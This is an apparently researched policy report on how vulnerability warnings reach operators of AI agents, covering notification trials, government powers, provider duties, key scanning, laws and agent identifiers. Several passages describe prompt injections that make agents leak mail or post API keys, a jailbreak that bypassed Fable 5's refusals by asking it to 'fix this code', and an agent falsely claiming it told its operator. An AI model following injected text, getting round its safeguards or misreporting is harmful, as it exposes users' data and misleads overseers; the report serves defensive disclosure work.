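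To study where warnings get lost, Stock and colleagues (2016) sent 35,832 reports about more than 44,000 vulnerable websites for *Hey, You Have a Problem*. They used general email addresses, domain registration contacts, hosting companies and response teams. Only 2,064 reports, or 5.8%, reached a recipient. When the site's owner read the report, the chance of a repair was about 40%. These figures imply that roughly two in every hundred reports arrived and led to a repair.

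In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock and colleagues (2018) ran a second trial with more than 24,000 domains and also tried social media and the telephone as alternatives to email. Neither looked much more promising. Spam filters stopped some messages, and some people who received one did not trust it. Others knew about the vulnerability but still hesitated to fix it.

Later results were better when the sender had a reliable way to contact the owner. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass et al., 2021) studied 4,754 German websites that used a visitor-counting service in a way that could break data protection law. German law requires most sites to publish a postal address, so the researchers could send letters as well as email. They also varied the apparent sender and the reason given for acting. Letters from a legal research group that called the problem a breach of the law led to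 repairs in 76.3% of cases, compared with 33.9% for emails from computer scientists that called it a privacy issue.

Internet providers can also quarantine customers, because they control the customers' connections. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin et al., 2019) reports a trial with 220 customers of a medium-sized provider who had home devices infected with Mirai, malware that attackers use to flood websites with traffic. The trial randomly assigned the customers to three groups. The provider quarantined the first group, so anyone in it who tried to browse the web saw a page explaining the infection. It only emailed the second group and did not contact the third. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin et al., 2019) compared similar measures for 1,688 customers whose machines were not infected but ran services that attackers could misuse.

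| Study | Warning | Repaired after the warning | Repaired without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durumeric and colleagues | Email to the network's abuse contact | 39.5% after eight days | 26.8% |
| Stock and colleagues (2016) | Several channels, mostly email | About a quarter after a month | Only slightly fewer |
| Maass and colleagues | Letter or email to the website's owner | 56.6% | 9.2% |
| Çetin and colleagues, infected devices | Quarantine | 92% within 14 days | 58–74% |
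| Çetin and colleagues, infected devices | Email only | No detectable improvement | 58–74% |
| Çetin and colleagues, misusable services | Quarantine | 87% | More than half |
| Çetin and colleagues, misusable services | Email only | 76% | More than half |

The last column shows why claims of success need a control group. Without one, the provider in the Mirai trial could have emailed its customers, seen more than half of the infections disappear and concluded that the emails had worked.

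### Which results apply to agents

An agent's operator on a rented server should be at least as hard to reach with a warning as a website's owner was in 2016, because the difficulty of delivery doesn't depend on what is wrong with the machine. Operators will probably also distrust warnings as website owners did, and perhaps more. A message that tells an operator to change an agent's settings or run a command looks very much like an attack, and attackers will presumably send such messages.

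The advice to include full details is harder to apply here because Li and colleagues wrote to people, whereas a message about an agent may pass through the agent itself. It is safer to give the details to the hosting company and keep any hostile text out of the part meant for forwarding. The operator can then get the rest through a channel the agent does not read.

Repairs without a warning may be less common for agents. Restarting a device removes Mirai from its memory, which probably explains part of the high repair rate in the control group, but an unsafe permission remains after a restart. However, people also experiment with agents and abandon them, and an abandoned instance disappears when its owner stops paying for the server. Researchers who test warnings for agents will need to count instances that disappear separately from those that somebody repaired.

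Quarantine looks promising, but hosting companies would have to adapt it. A quarantined household finds out when somebody opens a browser. Nobody browses the web from a rented server, so the company would have to put the explanation in its control panel and perhaps block only the port on which the agent accepts commands. Blocking the port would protect an OpenClaw instance with an exposed control page, but not the email agent, which fetches messages through an outgoing connection. Blocking that connection too would stop the agent's legitimate work, and an unhappy operator could move to a competitor the same day.

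Speed matters more now than it did in these trials. Durumeric and colleagues measured repairs after eight days. In DIVD's case, Muncaster reports, the attackers took seconds to get from the helpdesk program to full control of the machine. Owners sometimes act fairly quickly too. After hackers tampered with supermarket refrigerators in France in October 2026 and some caught fire, the number of exposed controllers of one model fell from more than 550 to about 350 within days, according to Shadowserver's *Media Coverage*. But more than 1,000 servers running the code-sharing software GitLab still lacked a critical repair three weeks after it became available, while attackers were already exploiting the flaw.

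### Government powers to find the owner

A government can require or authorise steps that a private finder cannot take. Japan's NOTICE programme, which began in February 2019, looks for poorly protected internet-connected devices such as cameras and routers. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a public research body, tries to log in to them with common passwords. When it succeeds, it gives the address and time to the internet provider, which identifies and warns the customer, so NICT never needs to learn the customer's name.

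Logging in to somebody else's device is normally an offence in Japan, so parliament first had to change the law that governs NICT. The original permission was for five years. A 2023 amendment let the work continue from April 2024 and extended it to devices with known software vulnerabilities.

The first results, from 2019, covered 33 internet providers with about 90 million addresses. NICT found between 31,000 and 42,000 devices that prompted for a username and password, and got into 147 of them, fewer than one in 200. This low rate is reassuring about the passwords NICT tried but is little evidence about other weaknesses. The method would suit agents that accept a trivial password, as OpenClaw did when Cruz set a one-letter token. But it depends on cooperation from Japanese internet providers, so it would miss an agent that somebody in Osaka runs on a server in California.

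Since January 2021, section 2209 of the Homeland Security Act has allowed the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, to subpoena companies such as internet providers when it finds a vulnerable system and cannot identify the owner. CISA can obtain basic subscriber details, such as a name and address, and must notify the owner within seven days of receiving them. The law does not require the owner to fix the vulnerability.

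The power covers only systems of a kind commonly used for industrial, commercial, scientific or governmental work related to critical infrastructure, and CISA must have reason to believe that the vulnerability relates to such infrastructure. An agent on a hospital's network could qualify. Congress excluded personal devices, including home computers and household routers, so an agent on a home laptop would not. If an agent runs on a rented server, CISA may be unable to show a link to critical infrastructure until it knows who the operator is.

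CISA also used this power in its Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot, which Congress created in 2022 and the agency started in January 2023. CISA looked for vulnerabilities that ransomware gangs commonly exploit and warned the organisations that had them. In 2023 it sent 1,754 notices, and in 852 cases, or 49%, the owner then repaired the device, protected it in some other way or took it offline. This rate compares well with those in the academic trials, but the pilot had no control group, and organisations may pay more attention to a government agency than to a university. The law gave the pilot four years, so its mandate ended in March 2026 unless Congress extended it, but the subpoena power does not depend on the pilot.

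Governments sometimes repair machines without waiting for their owners. In November 2026, the US Department of Justice announced that it had removed the Gootloader malware from over 100 servers, including hacked websites. According to Shadowserver's *Media Coverage*, the foundation worked with internet providers and national response teams to find other infected systems and help notify the victims. Officials could in principle do the same for a dangerous agent, but no owner wants malware, whereas an agent's owner may have chosen its settings on purpose.

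Private companies can occasionally do something similar when a flaw in the software allows it. The security company Eye Security found that Time4Popcorn, an abandoned video program, was still checking for updates at a web address whose registration had lapsed. An attacker who registered the address could have taken over millions of computers. Eye Security registered it first, disabled the updater and later handed the address to Shadowserver. It did not have to identify any of the computers' owners. This would work for an abandoned agent framework only if it had the same weakness.

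### Asking the agent to tell its operator

The finder may know only the address where the agent receives messages. Sending a warning there takes little effort, and the agent may be in regular contact with its operator. But whether a private message reaches the operator depends on what the agent does with it, which was not true of Scott Shambaugh's public appeal.

A secure agent has good reason to distrust a warning sent to it, because messages from strangers that ask for urgent action are a common form of prompt injection. Training against such attacks teaches models to ignore these messages, so the agents most likely to act on the warning may be the ones that are easiest to attack. An agent could also decide that the sender is hostile and block further messages, or reply that it has informed its operator when it has not.

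The finder can reduce these problems by writing that there is a security concern, giving a way to make contact and asking for a person to read the message. The finder should not ask the agent to change a setting, run a command or reveal who its operator is. Even a cautious agent can safely show the message to its operator, because the operator then decides what to believe. The finder should wait for evidence that a person has replied before sending any details.

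Framework maintainers could make warnings reach operators more dependably by having an agent's mail connection forward them automatically. By long-standing convention, email addresses that begin with "security" or "abuse" are for reports of this kind. The connection could send everything for such an address straight to the operator, without letting the model read or answer it. Hidden instructions in a message could not affect the agent, because it would never see them. Spammers would use the address too, so the operator would need an ordinary spam filter.

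A researcher could also try to use the vulnerability itself to deliver the warning. Text like that in Zenity's Moltbook experiment could perhaps make an agent open a warning on its operator's screen or correct its own settings. Either way, the researcher would be controlling someone else's computer without permission.

A finder who accesses a computer without permission to warn an agent's operator could break the law, even with good intentions. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access, and many other countries have similar laws. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but the operator could still sue, and states could still prosecute under their own laws. Ordinary email to an address that accepts mail from the public carries much less risk. A message designed to make the agent act against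 its operator's settings is harder to defend, and a finder with no contract or published policy to rely on should get legal advice before sending one.

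## What can the model provider do, and what must it do?

An agent that runs on a commercial model must use somebody's account with the model provider, so the provider may be able to reach an operator whom nobody else can identify. The provider can also change the model for every customer at once. The main European and Californian laws seldom require it to pass on a warning about one customer's agent, so what happens to a finder's report depends mostly on the provider's own policies.

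### What a provider knows about its customers

To connect an agent to a commercial model, a customer opens an account with an email address, adds a payment method and creates an API key, which the agent sends with every request. The provider uses the key to identify which account to charge. A request normally also contains the agent's instructions, the recent conversation and a description of each tool the model may use. The email agent's request would include the stranger's message with its hidden text.

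The provider keeps the text of these requests for varying periods, and some business customers arrange for it to keep none. Anthropic made 30 days of storage compulsory for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, so that it could study attacks on the model. It acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the change hurt it with customers. Without the text, the provider still has the account but may be unable to tell which account a finder is describing.

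Providers do contact customers about security problems. After a breach at Mixpanel, an analytics company it had used, OpenAI emailed the affected customers or the administrators of their organisations.

Sometimes the model provider has no record that identifies the operator. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's files, and anyone can run them without an account, as the owners of Ollama servers do. A customer who gets a commercial model through a cloud company such as Amazon has an account with the cloud company, so the cloud company has to identify the customer. *KeyPooling* (2026), a study of services that relay requests to commercial models, reports that OpenAI's terms forbid customers to resell accounts or transfer API keys. Customers may, however, build products for their own users. Whether a company resells access or builds a product, OpenAI's record identifies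 that company and not its users.

If the key was stolen, the provider's record identifies the victim of the theft, so a warning will not reach the person running the agent. The warning is still worth sending, because the victim is paying for the agent and can cut it off by cancelling the key.

### How secret scanning works

Providers already have one way to warn customers whom the finder cannot identify. Programmers often publish API keys by accident, usually by leaving them in code they upload to GitHub. GitHub scans for these keys, a process called secret scanning, and sends any it finds to the companies that issued them.

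The provider gives GitHub the pattern that its keys follow, such as a fixed prefix and a set number of random characters. GitHub then searches public code, comments and discussions for matches. GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program* explains that GitHub sends each match to the provider in a signed message with the key, its type and usually the web address where it appeared. The signature lets the provider check that the message came from GitHub. The provider then looks up the key and decides whether to revoke it, issue a new one or contact the owner. GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners* says this choice will depend on the risks.

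OpenAI joined in June 2021. According to GitHub (2021), OpenAI would disable each key and notify the owner, and the whole process would take a few seconds. Anthropic joined on similar terms in August 2024 (GitHub, 2024). The notice goes to whoever the provider has on file. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, emails the person who created the key, or the organisation's administrators if that person is no longer active.

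Outsiders can report keys too. GitHub, for example, lets anyone report a GitHub key, even a stranger's, without logging in. It automatically revokes valid keys and emails their owners, but it cannot restore a revoked key (GitHub, 2026). To limit abuse, GitHub accepts at most 60 anonymous requests an hour, each with up to 1,000 keys.

A project called KeyDrop does the same kind of work across the whole internet. By September 2025 it had found 103 different OpenAI keys, which appeared 4,700 times in total. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* praises OpenAI for accepting reports through a form that does not require the finder's name. KeyDrop also has arrangements with Google and Stripe, but Amazon and Microsoft still wanted reports by email or through a portal, which is slow for anyone with hundreds of keys to report.

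A provider can disable all of its own exposed keys the same day they are found. The alternative is to write to the owners. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, including 181 for OpenAI, in a search of about 10 million websites. The researchers sent 9,746 emails, many to standard addresses such as security@ or info@, and 58% bounced. Within two weeks the owners had taken about half of the exposed keys off their pages, but the number of keys that still worked fell by only 26%. A key removed from a page can also survive in an archived copy. The trial had no control group, though the researchers estimate that only about 10% of keys disappear in a month without a warning.

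It can do this only for keys it knows about. OpenAI tells customers that it immediately disables any key it detects on the public internet, so it had presumably not detected the 181 working keys that Demir and colleagues found. But they had started with 1,037 strings in OpenAI's format, and most of the rest no longer worked because either OpenAI or the owners had cancelled them.

Agents can also leak their own keys. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found strings that looked like API keys in posts by 101 agents on Moltbook, with at least one in Anthropic's format. Some may be expired or made up, which the provider can check by looking them up. If a key is real, the provider can trace it to an account even when nobody knows the agent's network address.

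### Whether the same route could carry other warnings

The finder of the email agent's weakness probably has no key, but could still send the agent a harmless message containing a long random string, then tell the provider the string and when the message was sent. If the provider has kept the text of its requests, searching for the string should identify one account. The provider could warn that customer and tell the finder only that it had dealt with the report. A finder who does not know which model the agent uses could send the same report to each of the main providers.

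The reply must be the same whether or not the search finds anything. Otherwise an attacker could use the service to learn which company's model an agent runs on and choose an attack to suit it.

The provider can quickly check that a key is real, but to confirm that an agent forwards private mail, it would have to read the customer's mail or repeat the attack. It could instead pass the report on as an unconfirmed claim and let the customer investigate. A fixed form with fields for the kind of problem, the time and a way to reply through the provider would be safer than the finder's own words, because a stranger could not use it to send the customer hostile text or a harmful link.

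As with a hosting company's warning, a notice on the page where the customer manages keys and payments is safer than email alone. But the customer may not visit that page for months if the bill is small and charged automatically to a card.

Revoking the key would get more attention, because the agent would stop working. It resembles the quarantine that internet providers used against Mirai, which worked much better than email. Revocation is a reasonable response to a leaked key, since anyone may be using it. It is a severe response to careless permissions, because the agent may be doing work that people depend on. The operator can also create a new key in a minute and carry on with the same permissions. Consumer Reports similarly notes that a provider may not want to cancel a leaked key immediately if a live service relies on it.

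Developers who can be reached directly should also be told directly. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes reports about apps that reveal their system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives the model. The reports went to the platforms that host the apps and to 368 developers who had published contact details. Some developers, including the maker of a popular travel planner whose prompt contained the key to a map service, removed private information or cancelled exposed keys. The platforms had acknowledged the reports but had not yet told the researchers of any repair.

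### Repairing the model for everyone

A provider can also deal with a weakness without looking for any particular customer. It can retrain the model or add a filter on its own servers, and the change takes effect the next time an agent sends a request. The agent's operator does not have to install anything or even know about the problem. This is a large advantage over the OpenClaw repair, which many operators were slow to install.

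Providers do not always say that they have made such a change. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes ways to extract the hidden reasoning of commercial models. A researcher named Green had reported the underlying weakness in May 2026 and said that the providers did not acknowledge any security implications. Every provider confirmed receipt of the paper's authors' own report, and afterwards the attacks no longer worked. It is hard to tell from outside whether the providers fixed the cause or added a filter that recognises those particular requests.

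Operators can be harmed if the provider improves the model without telling them about the vulnerability. If somebody had already used the hidden text against the email agent, a better model would stop further mail from leaking but would not recover messages already taken. The operator would have no reason to check the records or warn the people whose messages were in the inbox. The agent would also still have permission to forward mail without approval, which the next successful attack could use.

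### The Fable 5 jailbreak

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that bypassed the safeguards meant to stop the public from using its hacking skills. The US government restricted the model and Anthropic switched it off before the repair eventually covered every customer.

Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. The government heard by chance, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's statement give the times of the events that followed.

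| Date in June 2026 | Who was told | By whom |
|---|---|---|
| Between the 9th, when Fable 5 came out, and the 11th | Anthropic | Amazon |
| 11th | White House officials, then Bessent | Jassy |
| 12th, 1 pm Eastern Time | Anthropic, with 90 minutes to withdraw the model | The government, by telephone |
| 12th, 5:21 pm | Anthropic, with a formal order | The Commerce Department |
| 12th, evening | Customers and the public | Anthropic |

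Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, while a source at Anthropic described a call in which a national security threat was mentioned without details. Amazon may not have been the only company involved, since The Decoder's headline was *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

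The order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality quickly, so it cut off everyone. A provider may have a payment card and email address for each account and still know little about who is using it.

People disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave the model code with known or deliberately planted vulnerabilities. The model refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its output into test scripts by hand. Officials maintained that the method unlocked dangerous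 abilities. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all the models it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

Moussouris argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block dangerous requests, and it stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and an older model answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before, so Moussouris was right about the drawback, though not about whether a fix was possible. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

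The classifier took effect without anyone having to identify any operator. But this case was easier than the email agent, because the person who uses a jailbreak is normally the one the provider wants to stop, so there was little reason to warn other customers about the technique. In a prompt injection, the customer is the victim and their private messages may have been exposed, so they still need a warning even if the flaw is repaired.

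After the episode, Anthropic promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to have staff watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It also began working with other companies on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The published commitments do not include telling customers when someone finds a way to turn their agents against them.

### What providers accept and pay for

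Providers' reward programmes are mostly for faults in their own products. In October 2025, Google opened a separate programme for AI, offering up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, for attacks that make its products take harmful actions or leak a user's data. It excluded jailbreaks and asked people to report them through the product's feedback button. OpenAI's safety programme, which opened in March 2026, accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent if they work at least half the time. It also excludes ordinary jailbreaks. By contrast, Anthropic set up a programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a site that handles such reports, specifically for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities.

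Anthropic does not count a leaked system prompt as a security risk in that programme, and it publishes its own system prompts. This policy makes sense for Anthropic's prompts but less sense for an operator who has put a password in a prompt. The travel planner's developer would have needed the warning even if the model's maker thought nothing had gone wrong.

None of these programmes fits the person who found the email agent's weakness well. If the agent runs on OpenClaw and only calls a provider's model, the provider can fairly say that the product is somebody else's. The provider is more likely to accept a report that the model itself follows hidden text more often than it should, but somebody then has to show that the problem comes from the model and not from the agent's settings.

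The charge that providers pay for reports and keep them quiet rests largely on a case from April 2026. Aonan Guan, a security engineer, and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University attacked AI agents that work on GitHub projects. In this kind of attack, the attacker puts instructions in text the agent will read, such as the title of a bug report, and the agent carries them out. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, the method worked against tools from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Google's agent publicly posted its own API key. Guan got past all three extra protections on GitHub's agent, including secret scanning.

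Logan Kelly, citing The Register's coverage, writes on the blog of the software vendor Waxell that all three companies paid Guan, but that none issued a CVE identifier or an advisory and nobody told users of older versions. In an account that ThreatCluster's *Comment and Control* reproduces, Guan confirms that Google paid $1,337 and says that it credited five researchers.

Guan did publish the reports, but Kelly's complaint about the missing advisories is stronger. Many security tools check a project's software against databases of advisories, so they miss flaws described only on a researcher's blog. GitHub advises its users to stay on one exact version of any outside tool that runs automatically in their projects, so that nobody can slip in a harmful update. A user who followed this advice could have kept running a vulnerable version of Anthropic's or Google's tool without hearing about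 the problem. An advisory matters less for GitHub's agent, which runs as a service that GitHub can update itself.

Green reported a weakness that the providers did not treat as a security matter, and the researchers who studied system prompts were still waiting for news from the platforms. A finder often has to repeat the attack to learn whether a report has led to any change.

### Anthropic's archived SQLite server

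Providers also publish software that other people build into their agents. Anthropic released a small example program that let a model read and write an SQLite database. The security company Trend Micro found that the program was vulnerable to SQL injection, a flaw that programmers know how to prevent.

Trend Micro showed how the weakness could also be used for prompt injection. An attacker submits a support request that plants instructions in the database. When an agent later reads the request, it may trust the instructions and, for example, email customer records to the attacker.

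By the time Trend Micro reported this in June 2025, Anthropic had archived the program on GitHub, making it read-only. People had already copied it more than 5,000 times. Anthropic replied that archived projects were outside the scope of its disclosure programme and that it did not plan a patch.

This position has some merit. The program was an example, and a company that had to maintain every example forever would probably publish fewer. A patch would not have reached the forks automatically, because each fork's owner has to bring in the change. The 5,000 forks also do not mean 5,000 running agents, since people often copy a project and never use it.

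Short of a full repair, Anthropic could have published an advisory with the few corrected lines. That would have taken little work and given the owners of forks a fix they could find. These owners were also unusually easy to reach, because GitHub lists public forks and the accounts that hold them. Many people had presumably copied the program because it came from Anthropic, and they had no other obvious source for a warning.

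### Duties now in force

Three recent laws require some AI or software companies to report security or safety problems. They differ in what triggers a report and who receives it.

| Law | Applies from | Trigger | Authorities | Customers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting rules | 11 September 2026 | Attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product, or a severe incident affects its security | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours | Affected users, and all users where appropriate | Not automatically, but the response team can inform the public about a severe incident |
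| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | A serious incident involving one of the most powerful models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay | No notice of incidents | No notice of incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |

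The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to what an unknown operator needs, because it lets the response team warn a manufacturer's users if the manufacturer is slow to do so. But a manufacturer has to report a vulnerability only when it has reliable evidence that someone malicious has exploited it, and a demonstration by a well-meaning finder does not count. The Act generally covers products and not services, so a model that customers reach only over the internet is probably outside it, while a downloadable coding agent and the hosted model that its maker built for it are probably inside. Volunteers who write open-source software non-commercially do not have to report vulnerabilities.

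The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, with some room for delay, which will make silent repairs to products much harder to justify. They will also have to tell the maker of a component when they find a vulnerability in it.

Under the AI Act, a model provider must give the companies that build systems on its model up-to-date documentation on what the model can and cannot do. This could include a general warning about hidden text, but it isn't an alert about a newly found attack. The Act also places duties on deployers, the organisations that use those systems in their work. Someone running an agent for purely personal purposes is not a deployer. A deployer that notices a serious incident with a system the Act classes as high-risk, such as one that screens job applicants, must inform the system's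 provider immediately. An agent that sorts someone's mail would not usually be high-risk. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them to December 2027.

Critical safety incidents under California's law include deaths or injuries from the theft of a model or from a loss of control over one, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. One leaking inbox is far less serious. Amazon's jailbreak would probably not have triggered any of the three laws either, even if all of them had applied in June.

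### Whether providers should have to pass warnings on

A duty to forward warnings would fill part of this gap. The provider may be the only company with a working address for the operator, and the finder would not have to learn who the operator is. Canada has required internet providers to do something similar since 2015. A copyright owner who suspects a subscriber of illegal copying sends a notice to the provider, which must forward it and keep a record of whose connection it was. The copyright owner needs a court order to get the subscriber's name.

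Privacy is a stronger objection for a model provider than for an internet provider. An internet provider can match an address and a time without reading anything, but a model provider would have to search the text of many customers' requests to find the email agent from a random string. Companies that pay for confidentiality might reasonably object even to an automated search. Looking up a leaked key does not raise this problem, so a duty could begin with reports that include a key or another account identifier.

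False reports are a risk too. Some Canadian copyright owners used the notices to demand money from subscribers, and in 2018 Parliament barred notices containing such demands. People could send bogus warnings about agents to annoy a competitor, or to trick an operator into changing a safe setting. The fixed form would limit this, and so would a rule that a provider must not suspend an account because of an unconfirmed report.

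The amount of work depends on how much the provider has to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic already handle leaked keys automatically. But a person would have to read a long description of an agent's behaviour and work out whether it made sense. A small provider might receive few reports but have nobody to read them. The law could exempt small companies or require them only to forward reports that match an account.

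Providers also object, with reason, that they cannot change a customer's settings. They can see from a request that an agent has a tool for sending mail, but not whether the framework asks a person before using it. This is a good argument against making them responsible for the repair, but a weaker one against requiring them to forward a warning. If the operator ignores the warning and the agent keeps leaking mail, a provider that knew about the problem might fear being sued and close the account to be safe. Legislators would need to specify that forwarding a warning does not by itself make the provider liable for what the customer does next.

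Even a well-designed duty would not cover agents that run on open-weight models. An operator who dislikes the warnings could switch to one, but most people who need a warning do not know that anything is wrong.

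## Would agent identifiers and attestation tell a finder whom to contact?

An agent could carry information about whom to warn, so a finder would not have to work it out from addresses and leaked keys. Researchers have proposed identifiers that could do this, and companies are building several related systems. As of late 2026, these systems mostly identify a company or a web domain, and a finder may never see them. None of those made for agents has a dedicated field for a security contact. When the operator is unknown, the most useful design may be one that forwards the warning without revealing the operator's name.

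### What an identifier would contain

An aircraft's tail number links it to its maintenance history, and a serial number lets a manufacturer recall a faulty product. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar identifier for AI systems. It consists of a unique string and a set of attributes, which are facts about the system or links to those facts.

One half of the string identifies the system, such as a particular version of ChatGPT. The other half identifies an instance, which in the paper roughly means one user's chat session, a narrower sense than CERT/CC's. Asking for a different answer to the same question starts a new instance, because the two conversations may develop differently. Reopening a saved conversation keeps the old ID. Sessions are identified separately because an attacker may have hijacked one while the others still work properly.

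An agent that handles email for months could go through many sessions. The ID of one session would help someone investigate how a private message leaked. But the permission to forward mail is in the operator's settings and carries over to the next session, so a warning has to reach the operator. The session ID helps with that only if its issuer can trace it to an account.

The attributes could include a system card (a document about the system's design and tests), a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, add that an identifier could carry information about the user, the developers and the company that supplies the computing power. Both papers favor limiting who can see some of this information. The user's identity, for example, might be available only to government authorities.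 The basic version in *IDs for AI Systems* includes only the system card, the incidents and the links between agents, so it would not name the operator.

In this version, the company that runs the AI system for its users, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, would issue the ID because it can see when a new session starts. Websites and other agents would receive the ID whenever they dealt with the agent. Auditors and regulators could get it later from those websites and agents or from records. Someone who corresponded with the email agent might therefore see its ID, but someone who found its server in a scan might not.

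One of the paper's scenarios is close to vulnerability disclosure. An agent malfunctions, perhaps after a prompt injection, and floods discussion forums with spam. The forums report its ID to the company that runs it. The company sees several complaints about the same ID, investigates, and may shut the agent down and tell the user. The forums never learn who the user is, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the company might not respond. In a second scenario, police trace scam calls. Chan and colleagues say IDs might only save time there, because internet providers' records could lead the police to the same people. A private finder has no access to those records, so an ID would help a finder more than it would help the police.

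### Why an operator would use one

An operator gets little direct benefit from an ID, so most of the pressure to adopt one would have to come from others. Governments could require banks to ask for an ID before an agent makes a large payment. Websites could accept fewer requests from agents without one. Encrypted web connections spread partly through such pressure, as browsers began to warn people about sites that did not offer them. Chan and colleagues nevertheless recommend only limited experiments for now and think that agents without IDs should still be able to use services.

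People who run their own agents are a harder case because no company issues the ID. They could be locked out if websites started to require IDs. The paper suggests a free automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to websites, but leaves the details to later work. Those details matter a great deal here because many unknown operators run OpenClaw or similar software themselves. A model provider could attach an ID to each response from its model, but that software sits between the model and the mailbox and might drop the ID.

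### Theft and targeted attacks

An attacker who copies someone else's ID could send spam or break into systems under it, and the innocent user might lack the expertise to show what happened. Chan and colleagues therefore say that investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive evidence. An ID's attributes can also go out of date. OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the system card. An outdated security contact would do more harm, because the finder might wait weeks for a reply from an address nobody reads.

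IDs can also help attackers choose their victims. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who obtains logs of agents' activity by ID. The attacker can pick out the valuable agents, see which websites they often visit and plant a prompt injection on one of those sites. The paper does not settle whether a person who knows an agent's identifier should be able to contact the agent. For security warnings, they probably should not, because a public address for every agent would give attackers another way in and the operator might still not see the warning.

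### Signed web requests

A website can already receive requests that carry a digital signature, which is much harder to fake than a user-agent string. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group on the subject in October 2025. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the group's method:

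1. Whoever provides the agent creates two linked keys. The private key stays secret, and the public key goes online, normally at a fixed location on the provider's own domain.
2. When the agent requests a web page, it includes the address of the public key. It also signs a short text with the private key. The text contains the name of the website, that address, a fingerprint of the key, and the times when the signature begins and expires.
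3. The website fetches the public key from the address and uses it to check the signature.
4. If the check succeeds, the website knows that somebody with a key published at that address signed the request.

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent". It also does not show that the agent is harmless. An operator can drop one address and start again with another. Somebody who intercepts a request may be able to reuse its signature on the same website until the signature expires, so Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. If someone steals the private key, the owner can take the matching public key offline, but each website will keep accepting the stolen key until it refreshes its copy of the public key.

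The person or company a finder can reach depends on who signs. ChatGPT Agent's signature leads only to OpenAI. A home-built agent could sign with a personal domain, which would be a much better clue to who runs it. But the draft discourages keys that belong to one identifiable person, because websites could use them to track that person across the web.

The finder also has to own the website that receives the request, or its administrator has to share the logs. The IETF group's charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, covers visits to websites meant for people, but not email, connections between agents or the identity of the end user. The finder of the email agent's weakness could send the agent a message with an ordinary link to their own page and check whether a signed request arrived. This would work only if the agent opened links and its framework signed requests, which few frameworks are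 likely to do yet.

The method is still a draft. The group planned to submit it for final approval in April 2026, but Meunier and Major did not publish the first version under the group's name until 1 September. Some companies already use earlier versions.

A companion proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), would let the agent's provider publish a small file that can give the agent's name, its purpose, how many requests to expect and a list of contacts. The example contact is a general support address for the bot. This would be useful to a finder, though a vulnerability report sent there would sit among complaints about traffic. The contact is optional, and the working group had not adopted the proposal as of its latest version, dated 27 October. The group's charter calls for a standard way to provide more information about bots,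 so the group could still add a separate field for security reports.

### Agent cards

In A2A, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, an agent publishes a file called an agent card so that other agents can find out what it can do. *A2A agent cards*, from specification.website, gives the file's fixed location on a domain, so a finder who knows the domain can usually read the card without talking to the agent.

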